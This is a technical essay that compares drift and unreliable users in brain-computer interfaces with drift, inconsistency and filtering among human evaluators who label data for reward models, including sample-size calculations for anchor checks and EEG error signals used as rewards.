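MINDFUL uses the version of this formula for nine numbers at once, which also includes the correlations between them. A change in tuning can therefore show up without labels. Two channels with similar preferred directions rise and fall together, but stop doing so if one of them drifts. If their correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while each channel's mean and spread stay the same, D is 0.37.

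The method therefore relies on channels drifting by different amounts. Like distribution alignment, it can miss drift that rotates every channel's preferred direction by the same angle if the user moves in all directions equally often.

### What happened to two fixed decoders

Pun and colleagues tested MINDFUL on recordings from T11 and T5, who had used decoders with fixed weights. T11's 15 sessions covered 142 days, and T5's six sessions covered 28 days. Both systems corrected for baseline shifts, so the remaining errors came mostly from other causes, such as changes in tuning.

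T11's decoder, trained on 18 earlier sessions, worked for about three months and then failed. The median error in the cursor's direction on each trial averaged 26.8° up to day 93 and 88.4° from day 100 onwards. Moving in random directions would give about 90°. Control had already worsened once before briefly recovering on day 93. T5's error rose from 39.6° in his first three sessions to 58.8° in the last three, although he too had recovered somewhat by the final day.

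The MINDFUL score followed these changes closely for T11, with a correlation of 0.93 with the median error in the same minute. For T5 the correlation was 0.72, so the score accounted for about half of the variation in his error. When the score was calculated without the decoder's output, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.59.

These are strong results for a method that uses no labels, but there is less evidence than the number of windows suggests. Neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 seconds, and much of the variation is between sessions, of which there were only 15 in one case and six in the other. The researchers also calculated the scores afterwards, so nobody has shown that recalibrating when the score is high works better than recalibrating on a fixed schedule.

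An alarm based on the score would need a separate threshold for each user, because the score went up to about 2.75 for T11 but only 0.9 for T5. Lost wireless data also makes the score jump, even though the decoder is fine. The score depends on what the user is doing too. When the reference contained movements in only one direction, the score was higher and generally followed the error less well. But a reference from 16 minutes of T11 using a computer for ordinary tasks such as web browsing still worked.

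### Why monitoring text can't detect evaluator drift

MINDFUL works because the decoder's input comes from the person who changes. A reward model takes only prompts and replies as input, so when evaluators swap their priorities, any statistic a developer calculates from the prompts, replies and scores stays the same, however sensitive it is.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) shows how monitors can miss a change in outcomes, using a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. Solozobov altered the outcomes in records of 1.37 million loans but left the applicants' details unchanged. Four monitors tracked those details and the model's scores and confidence, and their readings did not change in any period. This result was certain in advance because none of the monitors used the outcomes, but many companies rely on monitors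 of this kind.

Monitoring text can work when the inputs and the judgments change together. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that detectors without labels generally assume this, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise limits them to drift that alters the inputs. For example, users who have come to prefer short answers may start writing "keep it brief" in their prompts. If paid evaluators' preferences change, the prompts won't show it, because other people wrote them. Policy shift will also set off the monitor, even if nobody's judgments have changed.

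### What evaluators' behaviour can reveal

The closest equivalent to T11's brain activity is what evaluators do while they label: which replies they choose, how long they take and how often they agree. If labelling continues, developers can collect this data with little extra effort. They can also mix in anchor items, which evaluators have judged before. This means asking people again, but only about a small sample.

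The table shows how each signal would respond to different changes. It assumes pairs in which one reply is three points better on accuracy and three points worse on brevity, and evaluators who start with weights of 1.0 and 0.5. The response times come from the model described earlier, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Rushing means settling for half as much evidence. In the last row, the new replies differ by only one point on each quality.

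| What has changed | Choose the more accurate reply | Two evaluators agree | Average time | Match their own old answer on anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 70% | 0.21 | 70% |
| Everyone rushes | 68% | 56% | 0.06 | 61% |
| Half of the evaluators swap priorities | 50% | 50% | 0.21 | 50% |
| Everyone swaps priorities | 18% | 70% | 0.21 | 30% |
| New replies are more alike | 62% | 53% | 0.24 | 70% |

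Agreement falls while evaluators are changing their minds one by one, then recovers once everyone has changed. A developer who watched only agreement would conclude that a temporary problem had passed, just when the reward model's ranking had become wrong for everyone. The swap doesn't affect response times, because they depend on how strongly people prefer a reply, not which one they prefer. Of the four signals, only the anchors are unaffected by the change in the policy's replies.

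### The distribution of labels

The share of evaluators who choose the more accurate reply shifts with every change in the table, so developers can use it to detect a change but not to identify the cause. They also have to think of measuring accuracy. If the order of replies is random, the share who choose whichever reply appears first stays near 50% whatever people value.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which items from research papers they found annoying. Among items from the same source and year, one annotator marked 5.6% as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, and the rate stayed flat within each batch. Each annotator also labelled 80 hidden repeats. This annotator gave 67 of them the same label as before. Of the 13 that changed, two changed to "annoying" and none changed from it. The jump was visible from the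 rate alone, but there were too few repeats to confirm it.

A steady rate can also hide a change in standards. In the experiment in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, people widened their idea of mental illness to include milder symptoms when clear symptoms became rarer, although the effects were small. Something similar could happen as a policy improves. Suppose evaluators flag 20% of replies as faulty, and training then halves the number of replies with those faults. If evaluators start to flag milder faults in another 10% of replies, the rate stays at 20% and the dashboard shows neither the improvement nor the drift. We also can't predict which way standards will shift. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people usually become less willing to report something as it gets rarer, but they sometimes become more willing, and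 the direction can depend on whether they learn if each answer was right.

### Response times and agreement

Response times are less promising for detecting drift than for measuring how strongly people prefer a reply. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats them as a promising measure of preference strength, partly because labelling tools already record them. But people take longer when their preferences are weaker, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also notes, so evaluators will slow down when a policy's replies become more alike, even if the evaluators haven't changed.

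Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. They also sped up, from about 20 seconds a tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the timing of this change would not have warned of the fall in agreement. Their speed increased most between the first two batches, while agreement was stable, and had levelled off by the fifth batch, when agreement fell most, from 0.82 to 0.64.

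A better clue was that two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which suggests they had stopped considering each tweet. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. But the students spread the later batches over more days, so it is unclear from the data whether the delay or growing carelessness lowered agreement.

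Evaluators who share working conditions may change in the same way and so continue to agree with each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label under sustained stress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate reassurance. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data from preference evaluators. They propose looking for shifts that appear in many evaluators at once and mainly on distressing topics, after accounting for changes in the model and the guidelines.

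Attention checks can miss drift because they usually test only whether someone is paying any attention. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, found nine people who passed the checks while labelling small photographs even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. They selected these people because their accuracy had fallen, so chance may explain some of the declines. Accuracy could be measured because the photographs had known correct answers, which preferences don't have.

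### How many anchor judgments are enough

Repeating anchor items is the most direct test of drift, but developers have to plan for it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the more widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person judge the same reply twice, so nobody can measure drift in them afterwards. PRISM is one dataset that does, and it includes an example of the kind of item to avoid. An annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, presumably because it gave them nothing to have an opinion about.

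Suppose evaluators' new answers normally match the recorded ones on 80% of anchors, and developers want to know if this falls to 70%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fall. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the number of judgments as

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

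Here p₀ is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.7. The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are how many standard errors from the mean leave 5% and 10% of a normal distribution in one tail. The calculation is

n = [(1.645 × 0.400 + 1.282 × 0.458) / 0.10]² = [(0.658 + 0.587) / 0.10]² = 12.45² ≈ 155,

which rounds up to 156 judgments. Developers would raise the alarm if fewer than 117 of them matched. A correction for the fact that answers come in whole numbers adds 1/0.10, or 10, for a total of 166.

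Smaller falls take many more judgments to detect. At the same error rates, a fall from 80% to 60% takes 42 judgments to detect, and a fall to 75% takes 589. These figures apply only if the 80% is already known. If developers have to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, they need about 320 judgments in each period to detect a fall to 70%.

To test one evaluator separately, with anchors as one item in 20, developers would have to wait until that person had labelled 3,120 items. Ten evaluators could supply the judgments much sooner, with about 16 each, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for clustered answers, which multiplies the sample by

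1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If each evaluator's 16 answers had a correlation of 0.1, the factor would be 2.5, and 156 judgments would become 390. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels.

### Choosing anchors

Choosing pairs well reduces the number of judgments needed. If everyone swaps priorities, detecting the fall in agreement with old answers takes about a dozen judgments on pairs that differ by three points on each quality, but about 590 on pairs that differ by one. On those closer pairs, counting how many people choose the more accurate reply detects the change with only 34 judgments. But this count works only if developers have guessed which priority will change, whereas checking agreement with old answers can reveal a change that nobody expected.

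Checking evaluators against their own earlier answers usually works better than checking them against an expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compared the two methods theoretically and found that self-comparison worked better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when preferences were close to evenly divided. But self-comparison can't reveal a misunderstanding that was present from the start. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent.

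The way developers select anchors can also make evaluators seem to have drifted when they haven't. Suppose 80% of replies are acceptable, and evaluators misjudge 10% of replies in either direction. A developer picks 50 replies that the evaluators accepted and 50 that they rejected. Many of the rejected replies were acceptable, because acceptable replies are much more common. When equally accurate evaluators judge the 100 replies again, they accept about 61 and so seem more lenient. They agree with the old answers 77% of the time, compared with 82% on a random selection, and a developer who expected 82% would mistake the gap for drift.

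Exam boards have the same problem when they ask markers to rescore old scripts. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, show that both the rate of exact agreement and the usual test of average scores can mislead. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, ran simulations in which the usual test raised far too many false alarms when they selected equal numbers of scripts with each score. Their solution is to have a second person mark the scripts when they are first scored, then compare those marks with the later ones, separately for each original score. This reduced false alarms to about 2% on average. In the example above, a second round of judgments at the start would also have accepted about 61 replies, so the apparent leniency would disappear.

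### Checking after every answer

The sample of 156 is for a single test. Developers who check the results after every answer and stop at the first one that suggests drift will get many more false alarms. When Li ran a standard 5% test this way on data from an AI judge that hadn't changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs.

Li uses a method that works like a series of fair bets. In a simple version for the example above, a developer starts with a balance of 1. Whenever an evaluator's answer matches the old one, the developer multiplies the balance by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Whenever it doesn't match, the developer multiplies it by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. If agreement is still 80%, the average multiplier is

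0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1,

so the balance doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the developer looks. If agreement has fallen to 70%, the balance reaches 20 after about 110 anchors on average, although an unlucky run can take more than 200. Li's version adjusts the size of the bets as results come in, and it detected an unannounced change of model behind an AI judge in all 60 runs.

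Without drift, the balance tends to shrink. After 100 anchors, it would typically be below 0.1, so drift that began then would take much longer to detect. Developers can reset the balance to 1 every month, but each reset adds a new false-alarm risk of up to 5%.

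## People whose feedback carries little usable signal

Repeating a question reveals drift only in people who used to answer it fairly consistently. Some evaluators contradict themselves so often that their labels reveal little about what they want now or wanted before. BCI researchers have a similar problem with people who never gain control of a system, and they disagree about whether the person or the system is at fault. Developers of reward models have to decide whether the evaluator or the question is at fault, which determines whether they discard the labels or ask a different question.

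### The dispute over "BCI illiteracy"

Vidaurre and Blankertz (2010), in *Towards a cure for BCI illiteracy*, estimate that BCI control fails for 15 to 30% of users. Researchers often call these users "BCI illiterate." *A Comprehensive Review on Critical Issues and Possible Solutions* applies the term to anyone who can't get above 70% accuracy.

The estimate mainly concerns motor imagery, in which users imagine moving a hand or foot. At rest, the motor cortex produces a rhythm that EEG can detect, and imagining a movement weakens it. The weakening is strongest on the opposite side of the brain from the imagined hand, so the decoder can distinguish left-hand from right-hand imagery. Someone with a weak resting rhythm produces little change for the decoder to detect.

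Researchers have used this rhythm to predict who will struggle. Dickhaus, Sannelli and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting BCI performance to study BCI illiteracy*, recorded 40 people for about two minutes as they relaxed with their eyes open. The strength of the rhythm explained 37% of the variation in their later accuracy. Acqualagna, Botrel and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Fully Automatic Co-Adaptive … Brain Computer Interface*, repeated the test with 148 newcomers and found a correlation of 0.53, so the rhythm explained 28% of the variation. The relationship is real but a weak basis for turning anyone away, because it reduces the typical error in predicting a person's accuracy by only about 15%. Anatomy may matter too. *High Theta and Low Alpha Powers May Be Indicative of BCI-Illiteracy* mentions that scalp electrodes can miss activity in the folds of the cortex.

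Critics call the concept of BCI illiteracy methodologically weak. Accuracy depends on the person, the task, the electrodes and the decoder together, but calling someone BCI illiterate treats a low score as a trait of that person. *The Role of Values in Measurement* argues that this holds the user responsible for the failure, which can harm users' view of themselves and influence how engineers develop the technology. An engineer who thinks some people can't use a BCI has less reason to try another design.

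### How the failure rate depends on the test

The best evidence on this dispute comes from *EEG dataset and OpenBMI toolbox for three BCI paradigms* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), which tested the same 54 healthy adults on three kinds of BCI on two different days. The first used motor imagery, with participants imagining grasping with the left or right hand. The second was a speller that flashed the rows and columns of a grid of 36 symbols and detected the brain's response when the chosen symbol flashed. In the third, participants looked at one of four lights flickering at different speeds, and the decoder identified the light from the matching frequency in their brain activity.

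Lee and colleagues followed earlier studies in setting the passing score at 70% for motor imagery and 90% for the speller and the flickering lights. In the first session, 55.6% of participants failed at motor imagery, 11.1% with the speller and 13.0% with the flickering lights. In the second session, the shares were 51.9%, 11.1% and 7.4%. Accuracy in motor imagery had almost no correlation with accuracy on either visual system, so someone who fails at one may do very well at another.

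The share of people who fail at motor imagery also depends on the passing score and the method of analysis. The table shows how many of the 54 participants fell below each passing score, based on their published scores. Cross-validation repeatedly fits a decoder to nine tenths of a session's trials and tests it on the rest. The other method fits the decoder to the first 100 trials and tests it on the next 100, which is closer to real use.

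| Passing score and analysis | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, cross-validation | 30 (56%) | 28 (52%) |
| 70%, first half used to predict the second | 33 (61%) | 31 (57%) |
| 60%, cross-validation | 19 (35%) | 12 (22%) |

The choice of decoder can matter even more for an individual. In the first session, one participant scored 64% with a standard decoder and 90% with a decoder that searched several frequency bands. Chance also matters near the 70% threshold. Someone with a true accuracy of 74% would score below the threshold in about 15% of tests with 100 trials.

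People also change between sessions. One participant scored 45% in motor imagery and 38% with the flickering lights on the first day, then 77% and 94% on the second. But 25 of the 30 people who fell short in motor imagery in the first session fell short again in the second. Most of them therefore had a lasting difficulty with this task and this decoder, which is an assumption behind the search for predictive traits.

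Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody failed with all three systems, which is true only if one good session is enough. One participant fell short with all three in the first session and passed only motor imagery in the second, with 78%. Under each of the four other analyses of motor imagery, this person scored below 70% in both sessions. Still, the other 53 participants could use at least one system, so "nonresponder to motor imagery" is a better description than "BCI illiterate." The participants were all healthy and aged between 24 and 35, so the rates may differ for the paralysed people who need a BCI most.

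### Training the user and the decoder together

Users usually start by imagining movements without seeing any result, and researchers fit a decoder to recordings of their brain activity. Blankertz and Vidaurre (2009), in an earlier abstract with the same main title, screened 80 people this way and found two kinds of poor performer. For some, the researchers could fit a decoder, but it worked badly once the user saw the cursor move. For others, they couldn't fit an acceptable decoder.

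Vidaurre and Blankertz therefore developed co-adaptive training, in which users see the cursor from the first trial and the decoder changes as they practise. Vidaurre, Sannelli and colleagues, in *Machine-Learning Based Co-adaptive Calibration*, describe the method in detail. It has three stages within one session:

1. For three runs of 100 trials, users start with a simple decoder fitted to 48 other people. After every trial, the system updates its record of what each imagined movement looks like: new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × latest trial. A trial's influence therefore halves after about 14 more.
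2. For the next three runs, the system chooses the frequency band and electrode locations that work best for that user, and refits the decoder after every trial.
3. For the last two runs, the system no longer uses the correct answers. It adjusts only for shifts in the average signal, so these runs give a fair measure of control.

Eleven people took part. The table shows their average accuracy, where guessing would get 50%.

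| Participants | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 good performers | 82.3% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| 2 whose decoder had failed in use | 55.5% | 82.3% | 87.5% |
| 3 for whom no decoder had worked | 56.9% | 72.7% | 74.9% |

The improvement came partly from the poor performers themselves, who had apparently learned to produce clearer signals once they could see useful feedback. When the researchers applied the first-stage decoder to recordings from the later runs, it too worked better for them than before, especially for the first two. One participant who had no resting rhythm at the start developed one during the session.

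These results are strong evidence against treating failure as a fixed trait, but they come from only five poor performers, and no comparison group practised for the same time with an ordinary decoder. Acqualagna and colleagues automated the procedure and tested it in a much larger trial of 151 newcomers, with less encouraging results. The share of people clearly below 70% accuracy fell from 27% in the fourth run to 22.5% in the seventh and last.

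They suggest that experts' manual checks on the choice of frequency band may have helped in the earlier studies. They also suspect that the first three runs were too encouraging. The cursor could not move in the wrong direction, so users could believe they were succeeding when they were producing no useful signal.

This trial also shows how much the failure rate depends on how failure is defined. On average over the last four runs, 40% of participants scored below 70% accuracy, but only 11% did no better than guessing.

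### Answers without opinions

Evaluators can also be nonresponders to particular questions. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research, which has found since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions barely predicted their answers to the same questions later. People also form preferences as they answer, based on whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate.

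The researchers divide evaluators' answers into four kinds. The examples are ratings out of 100 from PRISM.

| Kind of answer | One person's ratings of the same reply | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 89 and 15 for a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching | Exclude or give less weight |
| Preference built on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
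| Fault in the measurement | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | Fix the task or screen evaluators |
| Real preference, though not yet settled | 63 and 85 for agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | Train on it |

They found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated identical replies at least 15 points apart. They assigned 25 to the first kind, 14 to the second, four to the third and one to the fourth. They looked only at ratings that conflicted, so these counts don't show that most ratings lack an opinion behind them. They also sorted the cases partly by topic, assuming that nobody has real preferences about greetings, so the finding that all conflicts over greetings reflect a lack of opinion is close to circular.

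It is also unclear how common such conflicts are. Ghafouri and colleagues report conflict rates for PRISM of 20% (of 683 pairs) and 55% (of 43,933 pairs) at the same similarity threshold, and don't explain the difference. Even the lower figure includes pairs whose replies differed and may have deserved different ratings.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that the two prompts in each of three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But all the raters together scored the first version 15 points higher on average, so people may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers did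 not.

### What happened when researchers filtered the evaluators

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed another measure to decide whom to filter out. They grouped the prompts by type of harm and calculated, for each person and type,

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the type / average variance of random groups of that person's ratings.

They take a value far below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a value near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But a careful rater can also score near 1. Suppose there are five prompts about violence and five about fraud, each set ranging from mild to severe. A person who rates both sets 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 scores about 1.1 and looks no better than random, even if they would give the same ratings next week. A person who gives 80 to everything about violence and 20 to everything about fraud scores 0. The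 measure therefore favours people who judge by topic over people who judge each prompt separately.

The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If both halves gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13.19 points that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as the effect of filtering.

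They also report that filtering reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To test this, they simulated drawing five raters at a time and took the majority's view. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. They don't give the total number of prompts tested, so it isn't clear how they arrived at 18.6%. They also didn't try drawing from a random half, which would have changed some verdicts too, because five people can easily split three to two either way on a borderline prompt.

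The data give little support for dividing people into good and bad evaluators. Inconsistency varied continuously from person to person, and demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. Inconsistency varied more than four times as much between types of harm as between people. Part of that difference may arise because the prompts for some types of harm vary more in severity. But the pattern resembles the results for BCIs, where success depended heavily on the task.

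### A reliability value for each person

The trust factor described earlier gives each evaluator a reliability value, q, in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(this evaluator prefers A to B) = σ(q · (r(A) − r(B))).

The table shows what different values mean when A scores 2 points higher than B.

| Reliability, q | Chance of choosing A | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | Typical evaluator |
| 0.5 | 73% | Less consistent, but still informative |
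| 0.1 | 55% | Almost no information |
| 0 | 50% | Choices unrelated to the scores |
| −1 | 12% | Usually chooses the lower-scoring reply |

When two replies are close in quality, the information in a label is proportional to q², so one label from a typical evaluator carries as much information as four from someone with a q of 0.5 or 100 from someone with a q of 0.1.

A low q can reflect indifference rather than carelessness. Someone who cares a tenth as much as others about every quality makes exactly the same choices as someone who cares as much as they do but has a q of 0.1, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether a low q comes from indifference or noise.

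Training estimates everyone's q together with the scores. Doubling every q and halving every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so developers have to fix the scale, for instance by setting the average q to 1. This also prevents the signs of every q and every score from being reversed, but it assumes that evaluators are reliable on average. In practice, a person's q measures how well their choices fit scores that mostly reflect other people's choices.

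### Why agreement can't identify a dissenter

Suppose most evaluators give accuracy a weight of 1.0 and brevity a weight of 0.5, while a dissenter swaps these weights. In half of the pairs, one reply is three points better on accuracy and three points worse on brevity. In the other half, one reply is one point better on both. For typical evaluators, the two replies' weighted scores differ by 1.5 in every pair, so they choose the higher-scoring reply 82% of the time. The table compares them with the dissenter and with someone who guesses.

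| Evaluator | Chooses the majority's favourite when qualities conflict | When one reply is better on both | Overall | Repeats their own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 82% | 82% | 82% | 70% |
| Dissenter | 18% | 82% | 50% | 70% |
| Guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The dissenter and the guesser follow the majority equally often, so the model gives both a q of 0. Asking them the same items again distinguishes them, because the dissenter answers as consistently as anyone else and the guesser does not.

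However, telling 70% consistency from 50% takes about 50 repeats per person, if we accept a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a guesser and a 10% chance of missing a dissenter. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20, which would leave a standard error of more than 10 percentage points. But in their example of a labelling project, five people each rate 2,000 items and see 5% of them again, which gives 100 repeats per person. At 50 cents per rating, the repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

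When developers repeat a pair, they should also swap the order of the two replies. Someone who always picks the first reply will then contradict every earlier answer instead of looking perfectly consistent. Developers still can't tell from repeats whether someone who always picks the longer reply values detail or is taking a shortcut.

### Excluding, downweighting, asking differently or fitting a personal model

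It is reasonable to exclude an evaluator whose answers to repeated items agree no more often than chance across many kinds of question. If the contradictions are all about greetings, it makes more sense to drop the greeting items and keep the evaluator. Excluding people can improve the remaining data, but it can't recover preferences they never had.

Giving an unreliable person less weight avoids a sharp cutoff, but the result depends on how the weight is applied. Suppose a pair has a true margin of 1.5, and half of its labels come from typical evaluators and half from guessers. Ordinary training learns a margin of 0.66. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each person's contribution to the loss by their reliability. If the guessers get half weight, the margin rises only to 0.90, because their labels still pull it towards zero. If the reliability value q instead goes inside the Bradley-Terry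 formula and is 0 for the guessers, the model learns the full 1.5.

Negative values of q need more care. If the dissenter labels only pairs in which accuracy and brevity conflict, the model gives them a q of −1. It then treats each vote for the briefer reply as evidence that the more accurate one is better. This is useful if someone has mixed up the buttons, but it counts a sincere dissenter's votes as support for the replies they rejected.

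Asking evaluators a different kind of question is the closest equivalent to offering someone a different BCI. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest an "unsure" option, a choice between acceptable and unacceptable for routine replies, and separate ratings for qualities that can conflict. Separate ratings could show that an evaluator judges both accuracy and brevity consistently and is inconsistent only about which matters more. Developers would still have to decide how to combine the ratings. The researchers don't test whether any of these changes makes evaluators more consistent.

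Co-adaptive training is harder to copy in reward modelling because preferences have no right answer to train towards. The BCI users were following a cue, so the system could reward progress towards the cued response. Developers can train evaluators to read carefully or use the scale properly, but rewarding them for agreeing with colleagues would teach dissenters to hide their views.

A personalized reward model, as described earlier, is the best way to handle a rater who consistently disagrees with the others, because it can learn that this person puts brevity first. It doesn't help with a rater who guesses, because the guesses reveal no preference for it to learn. If the AI system has to behave the same way for everyone, developers must also decide how much weight to give each person's model.

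Ghafouri and colleagues argue that models with parameters for each annotator wouldn't solve all of these problems, because a missing opinion, an unstable preference and a badly designed question need different treatment, which one noise parameter can't provide. The example of the dissenter and the guesser supports this argument. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

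### Whether filtering removes minority views

Filtering evaluators by agreement with the majority removes people with real minority preferences along with those who are guessing. Suppose a team consists of 70 typical evaluators, 20 dissenters and 10 guessers. When accuracy and brevity conflict, the whole team chooses the more accurate reply 66% of the time. Using repeated items to remove only the guessers raises this to 68%, the correct figure for the people who have a preference. Removing everyone who often disagrees with the majority raises it to 82%. The reward model's margin is then twice as large as it should be, and the dissenters have no influence.

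Filtering by consistency is safer, but it can still introduce bias. In PluriHarms, less consistent people tended to give lower average harm ratings (the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65), so a filter would mostly remove people who saw less harm. If those people held a more permissive view, the filter would make the reward model stricter than the population.

The pattern could also arise without any difference in views. If consistent people rate the prompts 65 on average, someone who answers at random across the scale will average about 50 and seem 15 points more permissive. Removing that person would correct a distortion. Repeating the prompts could show which explanation is right, because people with a permissive view would give the same low ratings again.

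A consistency filter can also remove people who are torn. On a difficult moral question, someone who finds both sides persuasive may change their answer from one day to the next, while someone who applies a simple rule never does. If developers keep only the people who apply simple rules, the reward model's scores will make the question look easier than most people find it.

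## What happened when brain signals were used as the reward

Evaluators normally have to stop and answer a question, but some researchers have tried to read the answer from the brain instead. A person watches a robot or a game-playing agent, and a decoder estimates from brain activity whether the last action looked like a mistake. Reinforcement learning then uses that estimate as a reward. The decoder serves as the reward model, so the reward can drift if the person's brain signals change or if their idea of what counts as a mistake changes.

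### The brain's response to a mistake

An error-related potential is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity when someone notices a mistake. Researchers first found it in tests of fast reactions, when people realized they had responded wrongly. In *Error-Related Potential-Based Shared Autonomy via Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chen and Lin describe a dip in voltage after about 80 milliseconds, followed by a longer rise between 200 and 500 milliseconds. A similar response appears about 250 milliseconds after someone sees an unexpected event, such as a robot turning the wrong way. The response is involuntary, and EEG can detect it.

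People find it hard to label a fast-moving agent by hand. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, asked online workers to press one key for an agent's right moves in a maze and another for its wrong moves. When the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, the workers correctly labelled 74% of right moves and 53% of wrong ones. When it moved every half second, they correctly labelled only 56% and 22%, even though the researchers had excluded people who responded to fewer than half of the moves. A decoder using signals from electrodes on the heads of 12 people watching the maze correctly identified 70% of right moves and 73% of wrong ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because people in a laboratory probably paid more attention than online workers.

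An error-related potential also carries less information than a comparison between two replies. It shows that something looked wrong but not what, and it can't rank two acceptable actions. It is therefore better suited to tasks where mistakes are easy to see, such as navigation, than to judging the tone of a reply.

### Turning the response into a reward

The simplest method gives the agent 0 when the decoder detects a mistake and 1 when it doesn't. In a 2017 experiment, this was the robot's only reward. Seven people used hand gestures to send a simulated arm left, right or forward, and the robot had to learn which gesture meant which movement. The decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong actions, was 91%, and ranged from 84% to 99% across people. The robot made fewer mistakes in the second half of the experiment than in the first. With a real arm, balanced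 accuracy was 90% and ranged from 73% to 98%. In both cases, the researchers had first trained the robot on another person's gestures with perfect feedback, which gave it a head start.

Later systems calculate the reward from p, the decoder's estimated probability that an action was a mistake. Some set the reward to 1 − p and others to 0.5 − p, so an action with an estimated 20% chance of being a mistake gets 0.8 or 0.3. Because the difference is always 0.5 per step, it doesn't matter when every attempt has the same number of steps. But if an attempt ends when the robot finishes the task, the higher reward does more to encourage slow completion, because each extra step adds 0.5 more to the total.

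### How decoder errors distort the reward

Suppose that right actions should earn 1 and wrong actions 0, but the decoder flips a fraction e of the rewards at random. On average, a right action then earns 1 − e and a wrong one earns e, so the gap between them is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

The gap in average reward between right and wrong actions is 0.8 if the decoder flips 10% of rewards and 0.4 if it flips 30%. As long as it flips fewer than half, right actions still earn more on average, so an agent can learn to prefer them with enough experience. But the agent needs about nine times as many rewards to tell right actions from wrong ones at 30% as at 10%. At 50% the rewards carry no information, and above that wrong actions earn more.

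A decoder can also make one kind of error more often than the other. If it misses a fraction m of wrong actions and wrongly flags a fraction f of right ones, the gap is 1 − m − f, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The 91% from the 2017 experiment corresponds to a gap of 0.82. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading. If 80% of an agent's actions are right, a decoder that never reports a mistake is 80% accurate but has a gap of zero.

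A smaller gap can change the agent's behaviour when the task has other rewards too. Suppose the right action takes longer, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.5. With a perfect decoder, the right action still yields 0.5 more than the wrong one. If the decoder flips 30% of rewards, the right action yields 0.1 less on average. Developers who know the flip rate e can fix this by replacing each decoded reward r with (r − e) / (1 − 2e), which restores the average gap to 1. This correction will be wrong if the decoder has drifted since they measured e.

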